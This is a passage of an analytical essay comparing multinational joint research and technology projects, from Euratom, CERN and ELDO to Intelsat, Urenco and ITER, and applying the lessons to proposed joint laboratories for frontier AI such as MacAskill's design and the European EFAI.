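Other members had different worries. According to Curli, Switzerland and Sweden feared that the public would associate CERN with the hydrogen bomb. The Scandinavians worried that fusion would take money from particle physics. These concerns were compatible with Britain's motives and gave Britain allies.

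The group met three times in Geneva between September 1958 and March 1959. It included scientists from most of CERN's members, observers from Euratom and the European Nuclear Energy Agency, and a representative of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It counted 210 scientists working on fusion in Europe and 288 in the United States, but put annual spending at $6.7 million in Europe and $28.7 million in the United States. Even so, it recommended against a new joint laboratory. CERN's managers then decided to stay out of a field with commercial and strategic importance. In December 1959 the council concluded that CERN was no longer making a significant contribution.

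Meanwhile, Britain was planning its own laboratory. Adams joined Britain's fusion advisory committee in November 1958, while he was still leading the CERN group and drafting its report. In December officials recommended a separate site for unclassified fusion research, which became Culham, on a former airfield near Oxford. Adams became Culham's director-designate in August 1959. That looks like a conflict of interest, although he had done more than anyone to get the CERN group started.

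In a short account, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls British reluctance an insurmountable barrier to collaboration through CERN. That reluctance clearly stopped the partnership with Euratom, because the letters and the council's vote both predate the group's scientific conclusions. It is less certain that British reluctance prevented a joint laboratory, because Euratom also decided against one and Britain had no vote there. Putting everyone in one laboratory might have been a mistake anyway, since physicists still had several competing ideas for confining a plasma and did not know which would work.

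The group was of some use. It carried on informally until 1964, held ten meetings in all and brought together about 250 people, many of whom later worked on Euratom's programme. Adams called it "more or less a private club". He later sat on a JET committee and helped get the project approved.

The proposed fusion project at CERN never began, so it was not a stall, but it shows that CERN's rules and habits could not make every joint research project succeed. Majority voting could not save the project when most of the members disliked it. Fusion power was decades from the market, which helped Euratom's members to cooperate on it, but this was not enough at CERN, where Britain had a strong national programme to protect.

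### Karlsruhe and Geel keep working

The JRC's four establishments shared an owner and a budget process, and had much the same staff rules. After ORGEL ended, Karlsruhe and Geel continued with routine work and research that the governments had already authorised, while Ispra and Petten, which Guzzetti calls all-purpose centres, had no real projects.

Karlsruhe studied the transuranium elements, which are heavier than uranium and include plutonium. Geel housed the Central Bureau for Nuclear Measurements, which supplied precise measurements that nuclear researchers and engineers depend on. One country's use of a measurement does not stop another from using it. Even France, when it proposed drastic cuts in 1971, wanted to spare most of the work at both sites.

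Size does not explain the difference, because Euratom's second programme had allotted Petten almost as much as Karlsruhe and more than twice as much as Geel. A rich host does not explain it either, because Belgium was one of the smaller contributors and Geel survived. Both survivors were shared sites that belonged to Euratom, so a shared site need not stall once the members have agreed on its location and purpose.

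Petten was better off than "no real projects" suggests, because it had a working reactor for testing materials. From 1969 the Dutch and West German governments jointly funded the reactor as an optional programme. Spinelli, the commissioner responsible for the JRC, listed it among the "useless projects" that the Council was preserving. Petten had lost its common purpose, but it still had some users, and the two governments valued the reactor enough to keep paying for it.

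The simplest explanation is that Karlsruhe and Geel each had a specific task. A panel advising Spinelli drew a similar lesson, recommending that the JRC take on only work that clearly needed to be done jointly, and avoid large industrial projects. The public services in the 1973 programme followed Geel's model. But the two institutes may also have survived because routine work needed fewer new decisions from a Council that could hardly make any. Survival is a low standard, and Guzzetti, who gives the institutes only a few sentences, does not show that their research was better than Ispra's.

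Geel also shows that a laboratory can have a clear mission that its staff will never finish. Asking whether the founders named something the staff could finish is therefore an imperfect test of a settled mission. Because a measurement bureau's work has no end point, Geel was protected from the question that ruined Ispra, which was what to do after the main project.

### The cases against the six conditions

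The table compares these cases with the six conditions drawn from theory. The entries are judgements, and anyone making them already knows how each case turned out.

| Case | Unsettled mission | Rival industry or agency | Results one nation can capture | Budget veto | Better options at home | Field outpaces laboratory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEL and Ispra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stalled |
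| Fast breeder contracts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | National work continued, no common reactor |
| Fusion contracts | Partly | No | Partly (patents) | Yes | Partly | No | Continued and led to JET |
| JET, 1974–77 | No | No | Yes (the site) | Yes | Partly | No | Delayed, then built |
| CERN fusion group | Yes | Yes (Britain) | Partly | No | Yes (Britain) | No | No joint programme |
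| Karlsruhe and Geel | No | No sign | No sign | Yes | Unclear | No sign | Kept working |
| Petten | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No common projects, two members paid for the reactor |

The budget veto is the easiest condition to treat as less important, because it was present in every Euratom case, including the successful ones. It cannot cause a stall on its own, but it may prolong one once members disagree about something else. The comparisons provide little evidence about the sixth condition, because ORGEL is the only case in which the field clearly moved faster than the laboratory.

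An existing rival looks like a more serious explanation. In all three cases where a member had a strong industry or agency to protect, the members built nothing together that they went on to use. But members in those cases also had better options at home, and these contrasts cannot separate the two explanations. An unsettled mission fits Ispra, Petten and the CERN group well, but it fits the fusion contracts less well, because the programme prospered even though "study fusion" was a vague instruction.

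Three other explanations for fusion's success also remain possible. One is that governments like being paid to do research at home. An association contract returned money to a member's own laboratory, which gave the laboratory's staff a strong reason to lobby for renewal. On this view, the fusion programme was at first a set of subsidised national programmes, and its members had not yet faced a hard choice. JET is the best evidence that the contracts achieved more than that, since the laboratories went on to design one machine together and most of them accepted that it would be built in another country.

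Another explanation is where the work was sited. Until JET, fusion had no single facility that countries competed to host, and West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands each had one of the JRC's smaller establishments. ORGEL was tied to Ispra, in Italy, so any argument about the reactor was also about Italy's share.

The third is Palumbo, who ran the fusion programme for 28 years. Both Guzzetti and Curli give him much of the credit for it. The JRC, meanwhile, went through several reorganisations and changes of leadership. Palumbo's patience and the national laboratories' trust in him may have mattered as much as the contracts he negotiated. No comparison within Euratom can test that, because the fusion programme had no other head until he retired in 1986.

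## What other joint technology projects show

Groups of governments have tried to develop rockets, communications satellites, enriched uranium and fusion reactors together, and all of these interest industry. In the preface to Guzzetti's history, Antonio Ruberti, who had recently been Europe's research commissioner, classes both the space programmes and Euratom's early work as research with industrial aims. The six conditions were not derived from any of these projects, so they make a fairer test than another look at Ispra. Only the first European rocket clearly failed, which suggests that commercial stakes alone are not enough to stall a joint project.

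### A rocket in national pieces

In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile on which it had already spent heavily, and looked for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. Krige's *The Launch of ELDO* describes how Britain had to win over France and then deal with German and Italian objections. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) formally came into being in 1964. The Science Museum Group's *European Launcher Development Organisation* lists its members as Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, with Australia as an associate. The first launch site was at Woomera, in the Australian desert.

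The members divided the work on the rocket, Europa, by country. Britain supplied Blue Streak as the first stage, France built the second and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance station and the Netherlands the radio links. Each government gave the contracts to its own firms and supervised their work. ELDO's secretariat had to make the pieces work together, but it could not give orders to the companies building them.

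This was almost pure fair return, because most of each member's money stayed in its own country. It also left nobody really in charge of the whole rocket. Blue Streak flew well from 1964, and the trouble began when ELDO added working upper stages. The French stage failed on both flights in 1967, and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In June 1970 all three stages fired, but the satellite's protective cover did not come off and the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit.

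By 1966 the estimated cost had roughly tripled, and Britain negotiated its share down from nearly 39 per cent to 27. According to David Darling's online encyclopedia, Britain and Italy pulled out in 1969, and France and Germany then paid 90 per cent of the cost of a new version, Europa-2. It flew once, on 5 November 1971, and failed, and ELDO never put a satellite into orbit.

Commercial rivalry does not explain this very well, because no member had a launcher business to protect. France did have a small national rocket, Diamant, which orbited a satellite in November 1965. Diamant was a much easier project than Europa, but its success suggests that the French engineers were competent and that the way ELDO divided the work was a large part of the problem. The members had also agreed to build a rocket without agreeing what it would launch, and by the late 1960s the satellites people wanted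 to launch needed a higher orbit than the original Europa could reach.

### ESRO, ESA and the choice to stay out

The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) started in the same year as ELDO, and all six of ELDO's European members belonged to it. It built scientific satellites and paid the Americans to launch them. The first was lost in 1967 when the American rocket failed, but seven reached orbit between 1968 and 1972. ESRO had its own technical centre in the Netherlands and placed its own contracts, so one organisation was responsible for each satellite. The comparison with ELDO is useful but imperfect, because ESRO avoided the hardest part of the job by buying its launches.

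ESRO's members also quarrelled. At the end of 1970 France gave notice that it would leave, partly because it wanted satellites with practical uses and ESRO was doing only science. A year later, the members agreed to keep a smaller science programme that everyone paid for and to let each country choose which practical projects to join.

In July 1973 they used the same idea to settle a bigger dispute. France wanted a new rocket, West Germany wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory to fly in the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a satellite for communicating with ships. None was keen to pay for the others' projects. Ministers approved all three projects as a package, with each country paying more than half the cost of its own and a small part of the others. France took on over 60 per cent of the cost of the rocket, which became Ariane, and much of the risk that it would go over budget.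 *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) covers ESRO and ELDO up to 1973. The European Space Agency (ESA) replaced both organisations in 1975.

ESA's convention makes the split between mandatory and optional work permanent. Every member pays for the mandatory programme, mainly science, according to its national income. Launchers, telecommunications and Earth observation are optional. A member takes part in a new optional programme unless it formally says it is not interested, and the participants agree on who pays what. The members must agree unanimously on the total for the mandatory programme, but they set it for five years at a time, so one government can't force the others to renegotiate it every year.

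This helped Ariane as supplementary programmes helped CERN, because a government that did not want a European rocket could stay out. France could lead the project without persuading everyone that it was a good idea. ESA had CNES, the French space agency, manage Ariane, which gave the rocket the single manager that Europa had lacked.

ESA also wrote fair return into its convention, as a formula:

return coefficient = a country's share of the contracts ÷ its share of the contributions

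ESA compares each member's share of contracts with its share of contributions, so a country that pays 10 per cent of the contributions and wins 8 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. Technically interesting work counts for more, so that a member cannot be given only low-technology contracts, such as those for concrete. The ideal is 1, and the original convention set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable figure. Like CERN, ESA evens out the contracts over time, so it can pick a better firm for one job and give the country that lost out more work later. In an optional programme the rule also helps attract participants, because a small country that contributes 5 per cent can expect about 5 per cent of the work.

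Ariane first flew in December 1979, and for much of the next two decades it launched about half of the world's commercial satellites. It was lucky to face less American competition, because the United States had planned to move most of its launches to the shuttle and then lost Challenger in 1986. ELDO's work was not entirely wasted, because Ariane's designers started from the first stage of Europa-3, a rocket ELDO had planned but never built.

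Fair return still costs money. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing it out at ESA because it spreads work among too many suppliers. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, about four years late. By then, the American company SpaceX had taken much of the market. Fair return is probably only part of the reason. It helped governments start a rocket programme, but it may have made it harder for them to keep up with a faster competitor.

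### Intelsat and the American lead

Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, shows that commercial and strategic value are not enough to wreck a joint project. Governments expected satellite telephone calls to be lucrative, armed forces wanted reliable links, and the United States wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in space. The governments involved, about eleven in all, could easily have argued over terms for years, but the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the system covered the globe in 1969.

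Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out Intelsat's terms for its members. Members invested capital and paid for the circuits they used. In return they received the service, a profit on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own the ground stations on their territory. Forethought had some reason to dwell on what went well, because it was looking for a precedent for joint development of advanced AI, which it later proposed in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

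Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. An American company, COMSAT, held the American share and managed the satellites. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. But if the members still disagreed about a budget, a contract or a launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget for two months but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

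European governments accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They had cables and radio links to colonies and former colonies to protect, but the national telephone authorities that ran the cables could also sell calls by satellite, so these authorities stood to gain from the new system as well as lose from it. The United States similarly gave a domestic rival a stake. The telephone company AT&T had wanted to build its own satellite network, and the law that created COMSAT set aside half the shares for AT&T and other carriers.

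The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted partners because a shared system made better propaganda and because other countries controlled radio frequencies and ground stations it needed. A telephone network also becomes more useful as more countries join it. A reactor design lacks this advantage, since an electricity company in Italy gains little when one in Belgium buys the same model.

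The other members still had serious complaints. COMSAT managed the system for everyone while also representing its largest owner. Members' firms could expect contracts in proportion to their countries' investment only if they matched the best price and quality, and American firms won nearly all the early contracts. Members also could not set up separate regional systems, a restriction that had effects outside Intelsat. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if it did not compete commercially. That condition helped convince France that Europe needed its own rocket, Ariane.

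The interim agreement committed the United States to renegotiate, and both sides expected the Europeans to have a stronger bargaining position by then. Talks began in February 1969, and the satellites kept working while they continued. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over the next six years, and created a procedure for approving separate systems. The United States had tried to prolong the old arrangement, which benefited it, as Scharpf's joint-decision trap would suggest. But it had already promised to replace that arrangement, and a two-thirds majority could settle the disputed parts of the text.

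Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. They had used its service for more than thirty years, so this was a closure rather than a stall. But they were never equal partners, which supports Nau's argument that unequal governments find it easier to create something together.

### Three enrichment programmes in one company

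In the 1950s the six Euratom governments dropped the idea of a joint enrichment plant. Two of them, West Germany and the Netherlands, signed a treaty with Britain in March 1970 to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest.

Urenco became one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium, even though it had looked like a worse prospect than ORGEL. Enriched uranium was a valuable product, the technology could also make material for bombs, and all three countries had their own centrifuge programmes. A committee of the three governments had to agree unanimously on important matters.

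The partners made it work by combining their rival programmes into one business, with each country owning a third. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands first built separate pilot plants with their own machines and settled on common designs later, so they did not have to choose between their designs at the start. Each country eventually had a full-size plant. The business also had customers, because light water reactors needed enriched fuel and electricity companies did not want to depend entirely on the United States. In 1974 the Americans stopped taking new enrichment orders, which made a European supplier even more attractive.

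Urenco is a company, not a laboratory. The three governments avoided what might have been the worst argument by leaving out France, which preferred a different technology and set up its own international enrichment company, Eurodif. Urenco's members still disagreed over exports, most bitterly in the late 1970s, when many Dutch politicians objected to supplying Brazil.

Urenco's most serious failure was a theft of technology, which was unrelated to stalling. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Checking the six conditions would not have helped anyone foresee this. A joint project can satisfy its owners and still leak dangerous technology, and each additional partner or subcontractor adds another place from which it can be stolen.

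### ITER's parts and its timetable

ITER, under construction in southern France, is meant to show that fusion power is feasible. It is a tokamak like JET but far larger. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally, according to ITER (2026).

Members make most of these contributions in parts instead of money because they want their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, which a cash payment would not guarantee. For the same reason, several members often make the same kind of part. Six of them produced superconducting material for the largest set of magnets, and Europe and Japan then made the coils. Europe and South Korea each made sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)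 reported in October that the last European section had reached the site. Several companies, including Ansaldo Nucleare and Westinghouse, had worked on it.

These parts have to fit together precisely. On 25 and 26 November 2026, the assembly crew lowered the seventh of nine modules into place between two others, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). Each module combines a section of the vessel with a thermal shield and two magnet coils. A few years earlier, engineers had found that the edges of some vessel sections were not shaped accurately enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the thermal shield had cracked. They had to repair both before assembly could continue.

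When ITER revised its schedule in 2024, Becoulet, one of its senior scientists, attributed the change to late deliveries, poor quality, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Only some of these problems come from dividing the work among countries, since a single government could also have made unrealistic plans. But ITER's central team depends on agencies in each member to order the parts, which is close to how ELDO worked.

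The members hoped to produce a first plasma in 2016, later moved this to 2025 and then, as NEI Magazine explains, dropped the early low-power demonstration. ITER now plans to start research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a real fusion reactor, in 2039. In 2025 it was slightly ahead of this new schedule and below its planned spending (ITER, 2025), and by November 2026 it was about six months ahead. The last two modules should be in place by spring 2027 or soon afterwards. This is progress, though the recent delay of several years made the schedule easier to meet.

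Nobody can give a single reliable figure for the cost. Voltgrid News repeats an estimate of 22 billion euros for the whole project, but *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at 25.8 billion, an increase of 4.2 billion. The two figures probably cover different years and prices. A deeper problem is that a member promises to deliver a magnet rather than to spend a set sum on it, so what the magnet costs in China or Russia need not appear in any common account.

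Having members contribute parts slows ITER down, but it may also make the project harder to break up, which is an advantage when the work takes decades. If a member leaves, the others lose components that they may not know how to make. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) discusses Russia's continued role in ITER despite European sanctions, and this dependence may be one reason for it.

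ITER has not stalled, since its members agree on what to build and are still building it. The greater danger is that it will finish too late. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy for commercial fusion, which aims to put in place by 2034 the rules and finance companies need to build the first power plants. ITER hopes to begin research that same year. If private companies make good progress before then, some members may have fusion firms to protect and less need for a shared machine.

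### Counting organisations instead of choosing them

A handful of well-known projects can't show how often joint bodies stall. Larger samples give some idea, although they were built to study other questions.

Gray's finding that nearly 38 per cent of organisations were zombies comes from 70 economic bodies between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at least for free trade among their members. Gray judged each organisation's progress by comparing how much its members traded with how much they would be expected to trade given factors such as their wealth, distance and language. An organisation that met but whose members traded less than expected was a zombie. The figure counts organisations across many years, so the same body could be alive in one decade and a zombie in another.

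This is a reasonable way to study trade agreements, but it has no obvious equivalent for a laboratory. Gray's result about staff is more useful. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials could act independently and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for hardship postings. It is hard to apply this result directly to Ispra, but Euratom's difficulty in recruiting scientists is consistent with it.

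Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist, has counted deaths among a much wider range of bodies. Her dataset covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed, having lasted 23 years on average. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rate from another widely used dataset, in which 200 of 534 organisations had died. Large organisations die less often, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

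Technical and scientific bodies were significantly less likely to cease to exist than most other kinds, and security organisations were the most likely to. Some of the oldest survivors, such as the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, set standards that everyone needs. They are much more like Euratom's measurement bureau at Geel than like Ispra.

These results are encouraging for joint laboratories, but death is a poor measure of failure. Nearly half of the dead organisations merged with another body or had a successor that took over their work. ELDO and ESRO both count as dead because they merged to form ESA, although ESRO had put seven satellites into orbit and ELDO had put up none. The count excludes Ispra because another international organisation created it, but Ispra would count as a survivor even if it were included.

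In the same count, organisations with broad purposes lived longer than those with narrow ones. This seems to contradict the argument for a settled mission, but both may be true, because a vague mandate makes it easier to find other work after the original project fails without making that project more likely to succeed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni later supplemented the statistics with detailed case studies, which are probably the only way to tell whether an organisation succeeded at its original project or survived by finding other work.

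### When commercial stakes do harm

The table applies the six conditions to the new cases. As before, the entries are judgements made with the outcome in view.

| Case | Unsettled mission | Rival industry or agency | Results one nation can capture | Budget veto | Better options at home | Field outpaces project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELDO | Partly | No | Partly | Large members, in practice | Partly | Yes | Never orbited a satellite |
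| ESRO | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Seven satellites, then part of ESA |
| Ariane | No | No | Yes (mainly France) | No | No | Not at first | Commercial success |
| Intelsat | No | Yes (cables) | Partly (contracts) | United States only | United States only | Not for many years | Global service |
| Urenco | No | Yes (all three members) | No (equal shares) | Yes | Partly | No | Large, lasting business |
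| ITER | No | Emerging | Partly | Yes | Emerging | Possibly | Late and over budget, still building |

Ariane, Intelsat and Urenco all had valuable products, so commercial stakes alone do not stall a joint project. Urenco also shows that national rivals can work together without stalling. The hypothesis therefore has to be narrower: commercial stakes endanger a project when it would take business from a member's own industry, and that member must help pay for it, can hold it up and would get no share of the proceeds.

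ORGEL fits this description almost completely. West Germany had its own reactor companies, paid a large share of the cost and held a veto, and nobody offered those companies a stake in the project. The successful projects each changed part of this arrangement. ESA let reluctant members stay out, Urenco made the rivals owners, and Intelsat gave telephone authorities a new service to sell while preventing most of them from blocking the budget.

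These projects also had customers. France was determined to have its own way into space, telephone authorities wanted more circuits, and power stations needed fuel. ORGEL had no customers, and a project can fail for that reason even if it has no rivals.

ELDO points to a factor missing from the six conditions, which is whether anyone has authority over the whole machine. A different government was behind each stage of ELDO's Europa rocket, while CNES ran Ariane and COMSAT ran the early Intelsat system. ITER suggests that a project can survive dividing up the work, but that the division can make it very slow. Such authority matters most for machines whose parts have to fit together exactly. Euratom's fusion laboratories could work separately for years without much harm because they were doing different experiments.

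This new version of the hypothesis fits the cases partly because they shaped it, so it needs testing on others. The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember CERN, Ispra, ELDO and Ariane for doing unusually well or badly. Eurochemic, the joint company that took on reprocessing after Euratom's founders dropped it, is much less famous, and projects that governments discussed but never started leave even less trace. Eurochemic ran a plant in Belgium from 1966 to 1974 and trained many specialists, then stopped as its larger members turned to plants of their own. If the typical joint project is more like Eurochemic, comparing CERN with Ispra exaggerates both how much governments can gain from sharing a laboratory and how badly it is likely to go.

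## Joint laboratories to build frontier AI

Companies sell frontier AI models and armies want them, so a joint laboratory that builds one lacks CERN's main protection, its distance from commercial and military interests. The laboratory can manage the commercial rivalry, as Intelsat and Urenco did, or stay so far from the market that its members have little to fight over. Most proposed designs take the first approach, but EFAI, which seven European countries launched in December 2026, appears to be taking the second.

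### From MAGIC to an Intelsat for AI

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. MAGIC would have been the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have worked in a highly secure facility and shared the benefits among its member states. The plan would have ended competition by banning all other development of advanced AI, but the countries in the lead had the most to lose from a ban, and no government took up the plan.

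In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published a design that would also permit only one frontier AI project. The United States would lead it, joined by close allies such as Britain and by countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. As at Intelsat, members would receive votes and profits in proportion to the capital they put in. The United States would hold slightly more than half the votes, enough for ordinary decisions, but the most important decisions would need a larger majority and therefore some allied support. The project would own the models, and members would stop anyone else on their territory from training comparable ones.

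The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, designed its "CERN for AI" in 2025 around Europe instead. EU countries would form the core, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. The laboratory would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. Like ARPA, the American defence research agency, it would give individual programme managers large budgets and a lot of freedom. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and companies would profit mainly by turning the results into products. The Centre estimated the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, mostly for computing.

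In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment, which doesn't involve a joint laboratory. Private companies would keep building AGI under their home country's laws, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns small stakes in Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Norwegians profit a little from both companies' AI without a treaty. But Norway has almost no say in what the companies build. Shareholders elect a board, and the host government, most likely the American one, could tax, restrict or take over the company.

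| Design | Who joins | Who decides | Who owns the model | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's US-led project | United States, close allies, countries vital to chip-making | Members, with votes by investment and a narrow American majority | The joint project | Members, in proportion to investment |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | EU countries and close partners | Member countries | The laboratory | Mainly companies that build on the results |
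| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Company boards and shareholders, under the host country's laws | The company | Shareholders, and the host government through taxes |

### Which conditions the designs remove

On paper, MacAskill's design removes more of the six conditions than the European one. Its ban on other projects would stop the field from outpacing the laboratory, unless China or other outsiders overtook it. Weighted votes would prevent a small member from holding up the budget. The mission would be fairly clear, but people disagree about what counts as AGI, so members could still argue about whether the staff had achieved it.

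The American companies are the main difficulty, because they would have to join the project or stop competing with it. Making them part-owners, the solution at Urenco and Intelsat, would be far more expensive here. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. Compensating its owners with shares in the project would leave little for allied governments unless they paid a great deal for their stakes.

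The Centre's laboratory would have rivals both inside and outside Europe. Mistral sells large models, and France would have to decide whether it wanted a joint laboratory to offer similar ones to everybody. American models would be on sale while the laboratory developed its own, as light water reactors were while Ispra developed ORGEL. But few European governments could spend 10 billion euros a year on a laboratory of their own, so most members would have no equivalent at home. That gives them a better reason to cooperate than France and West Germany had in 1965.

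Open global investment avoids a stall almost by definition, because it has no joint budget for anyone to block and a company can carry on when an investor sells. But it gives up most public control. A government that bought shares to make AI safer would be in Norway's position, outvoted by shareholders who mostly want the company to grow. Bostrom argues for this model partly because he thinks wide ownership gives other countries less reason to race, since they gain when the leading company succeeds. That works only while they trust the host government not to seize the company, and dividends would do little to reassure a country that feared military uses of AI.

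| Condition | MacAskill's project | Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled mission | Partly | Partly | No, each company sets its own |
| Rival industry or agency | Yes (American companies) | Yes (Mistral and others) | No, the companies do the work |
| Results one nation can capture | Yes, though shares soften it | Partly | Yes (the host country) |
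| Budget veto | United States | Depends on the voting rules | No joint budget |
| Better options at home | United States | Few on this scale | Does not apply |
| Field outpaces laboratory | Not if the ban holds | Likely | No |

### Would a laboratory that is catching up make AI safer?

Supporters of a joint laboratory usually cite independence and safety. The argument for independence is easier to make than the one for safety. It holds even for a laboratory in third place, since a slightly weaker model that no foreign government can switch off may be well worth having.

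If a joint laboratory stays a year behind the leading companies, they will already have encountered any dangers in the models it is building, and may have released similar models. The laboratory's caution would not slow them down, and its work could speed them up by giving them a well-funded competitor and teaching more people how to train large models. Lewis Ho and colleagues warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a joint safety project modelled on CERN and ITER could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, which have the most advanced models and might refuse to share them.

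One reply is that much safety research doesn't need the newest model. Researchers can use a model that is a year or two old to study how to read its internal workings or why it deceives people. A public laboratory could also publish methods that a company would keep to itself or never pay for. It would give governments staff who have trained large models and can tell when a company is bluffing. And if governments decided that companies should stop doing the dangerous work, an existing laboratory could take it over.

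The point about older models is sound, but it supports a much cheaper laboratory than the one the Centre proposed. The staff would be useful, though a government can also get expertise by employing people to test models. The laboratory could take over from the companies only after a political decision that nobody has made, and only if it were good enough by then. So the critics seem mostly right about safety as long as the leading companies are free to go ahead.

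This criticism doesn't apply to MacAskill's project, which would replace the leading AI developers instead of trying to catch up with them. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, argued in 2024 that merging the Western AGI projects into one would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power. Giving allies votes would reduce that danger, though not by much on the ordinary decisions that the United States could make without their support.

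### What EFAI plans to build

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded EFAI together with the European Commission. Five of the seven also founded Euratom, whose only other founder was Belgium. EFAI should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The founders' announcement suggests that EFAI is a research laboratory looking for what comes after today's models, although Telecompaper also describes it as a laboratory to work on frontier AI models. The Élysée described the work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", referring to the type of model behind today's chatbots. It said the research is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. It also promised continued support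 for Europe's existing AI companies alongside EFAI. EFAI could still build a frontier model if one of its new approaches works and it can find enough computers to scale it up.

This looks like a sensible way to avoid ORGEL's problem by staying far from the market, as Euratom's fusion programme did, but nobody knows how far from the market the next kind of AI is. Yann LeCun, a French-born AI pioneer who thinks language models are a dead end, founded a company in Paris to develop an alternative. It raised about a billion dollars in early 2026, so private investors will evidently pay for at least some research beyond language models.

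EFAI's mission is also very broad. The founders want it to keep talented researchers in Europe, produce breakthroughs, start a new generation of companies and strengthen European sovereignty. The staff could work on these aims for decades without clearly finishing or failing, whereas CERN's founders asked for two specific accelerators. The fusion programme began with an equally vague instruction and prospered, but it paid existing laboratories that had their own plans. EFAI is new, so someone must choose its first project. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of EFAI's advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

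EFAI's founders have promised open science, which helps with rivalry among the members for the same reason that CERN's publication rule did. But it works against the sovereignty aim, because American companies could also use the published methods and would probably have more computing power to try them. CERN didn't have this problem because its members didn't mind sharing particle physics results with Americans. EFAI could keep its best results private for a while or offer them first to European companies, but then its members would have to agree on which companies.

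### The legal form and what it leaves open

EFAI's founders want it to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EU created this legal form in 2022 for digital projects that at least three member states want to run together. The Commission must approve each EDIC, and has promised to speed up the procedure for EFAI.

An EDIC resembles an optional programme at CERN or ESA. Countries that don't want the project can stay out, and others can join later on terms set by the EDIC's statutes. An EDIC must have its official seat in one of its member countries, and its statutes must also specify voting rights and ownership of intellectual property. Since the Commission has not yet approved the consortium, EFAI has no binding rules on any of these points.

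The law lets companies join an EDIC, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission has no vote, though it can veto decisions about work that central EU programmes fund. Companies have promised most of EFAI's cash but would hold a minority of the votes. They could still stop a project by threatening not to pay, as West Germany did at CERN. They could do this once their five-year commitments run out, or earlier if the commitments are not binding.

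### A billion euros and 100 million GPU hours

The founders expect to start EFAI with more than a billion euros. Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, have committed 800 million over five years, or 160 million a year. At 400,000 euros per person, the yearly sum would pay for 400 researchers and engineers, which is enough for a serious research laboratory, but would leave nothing for computers.

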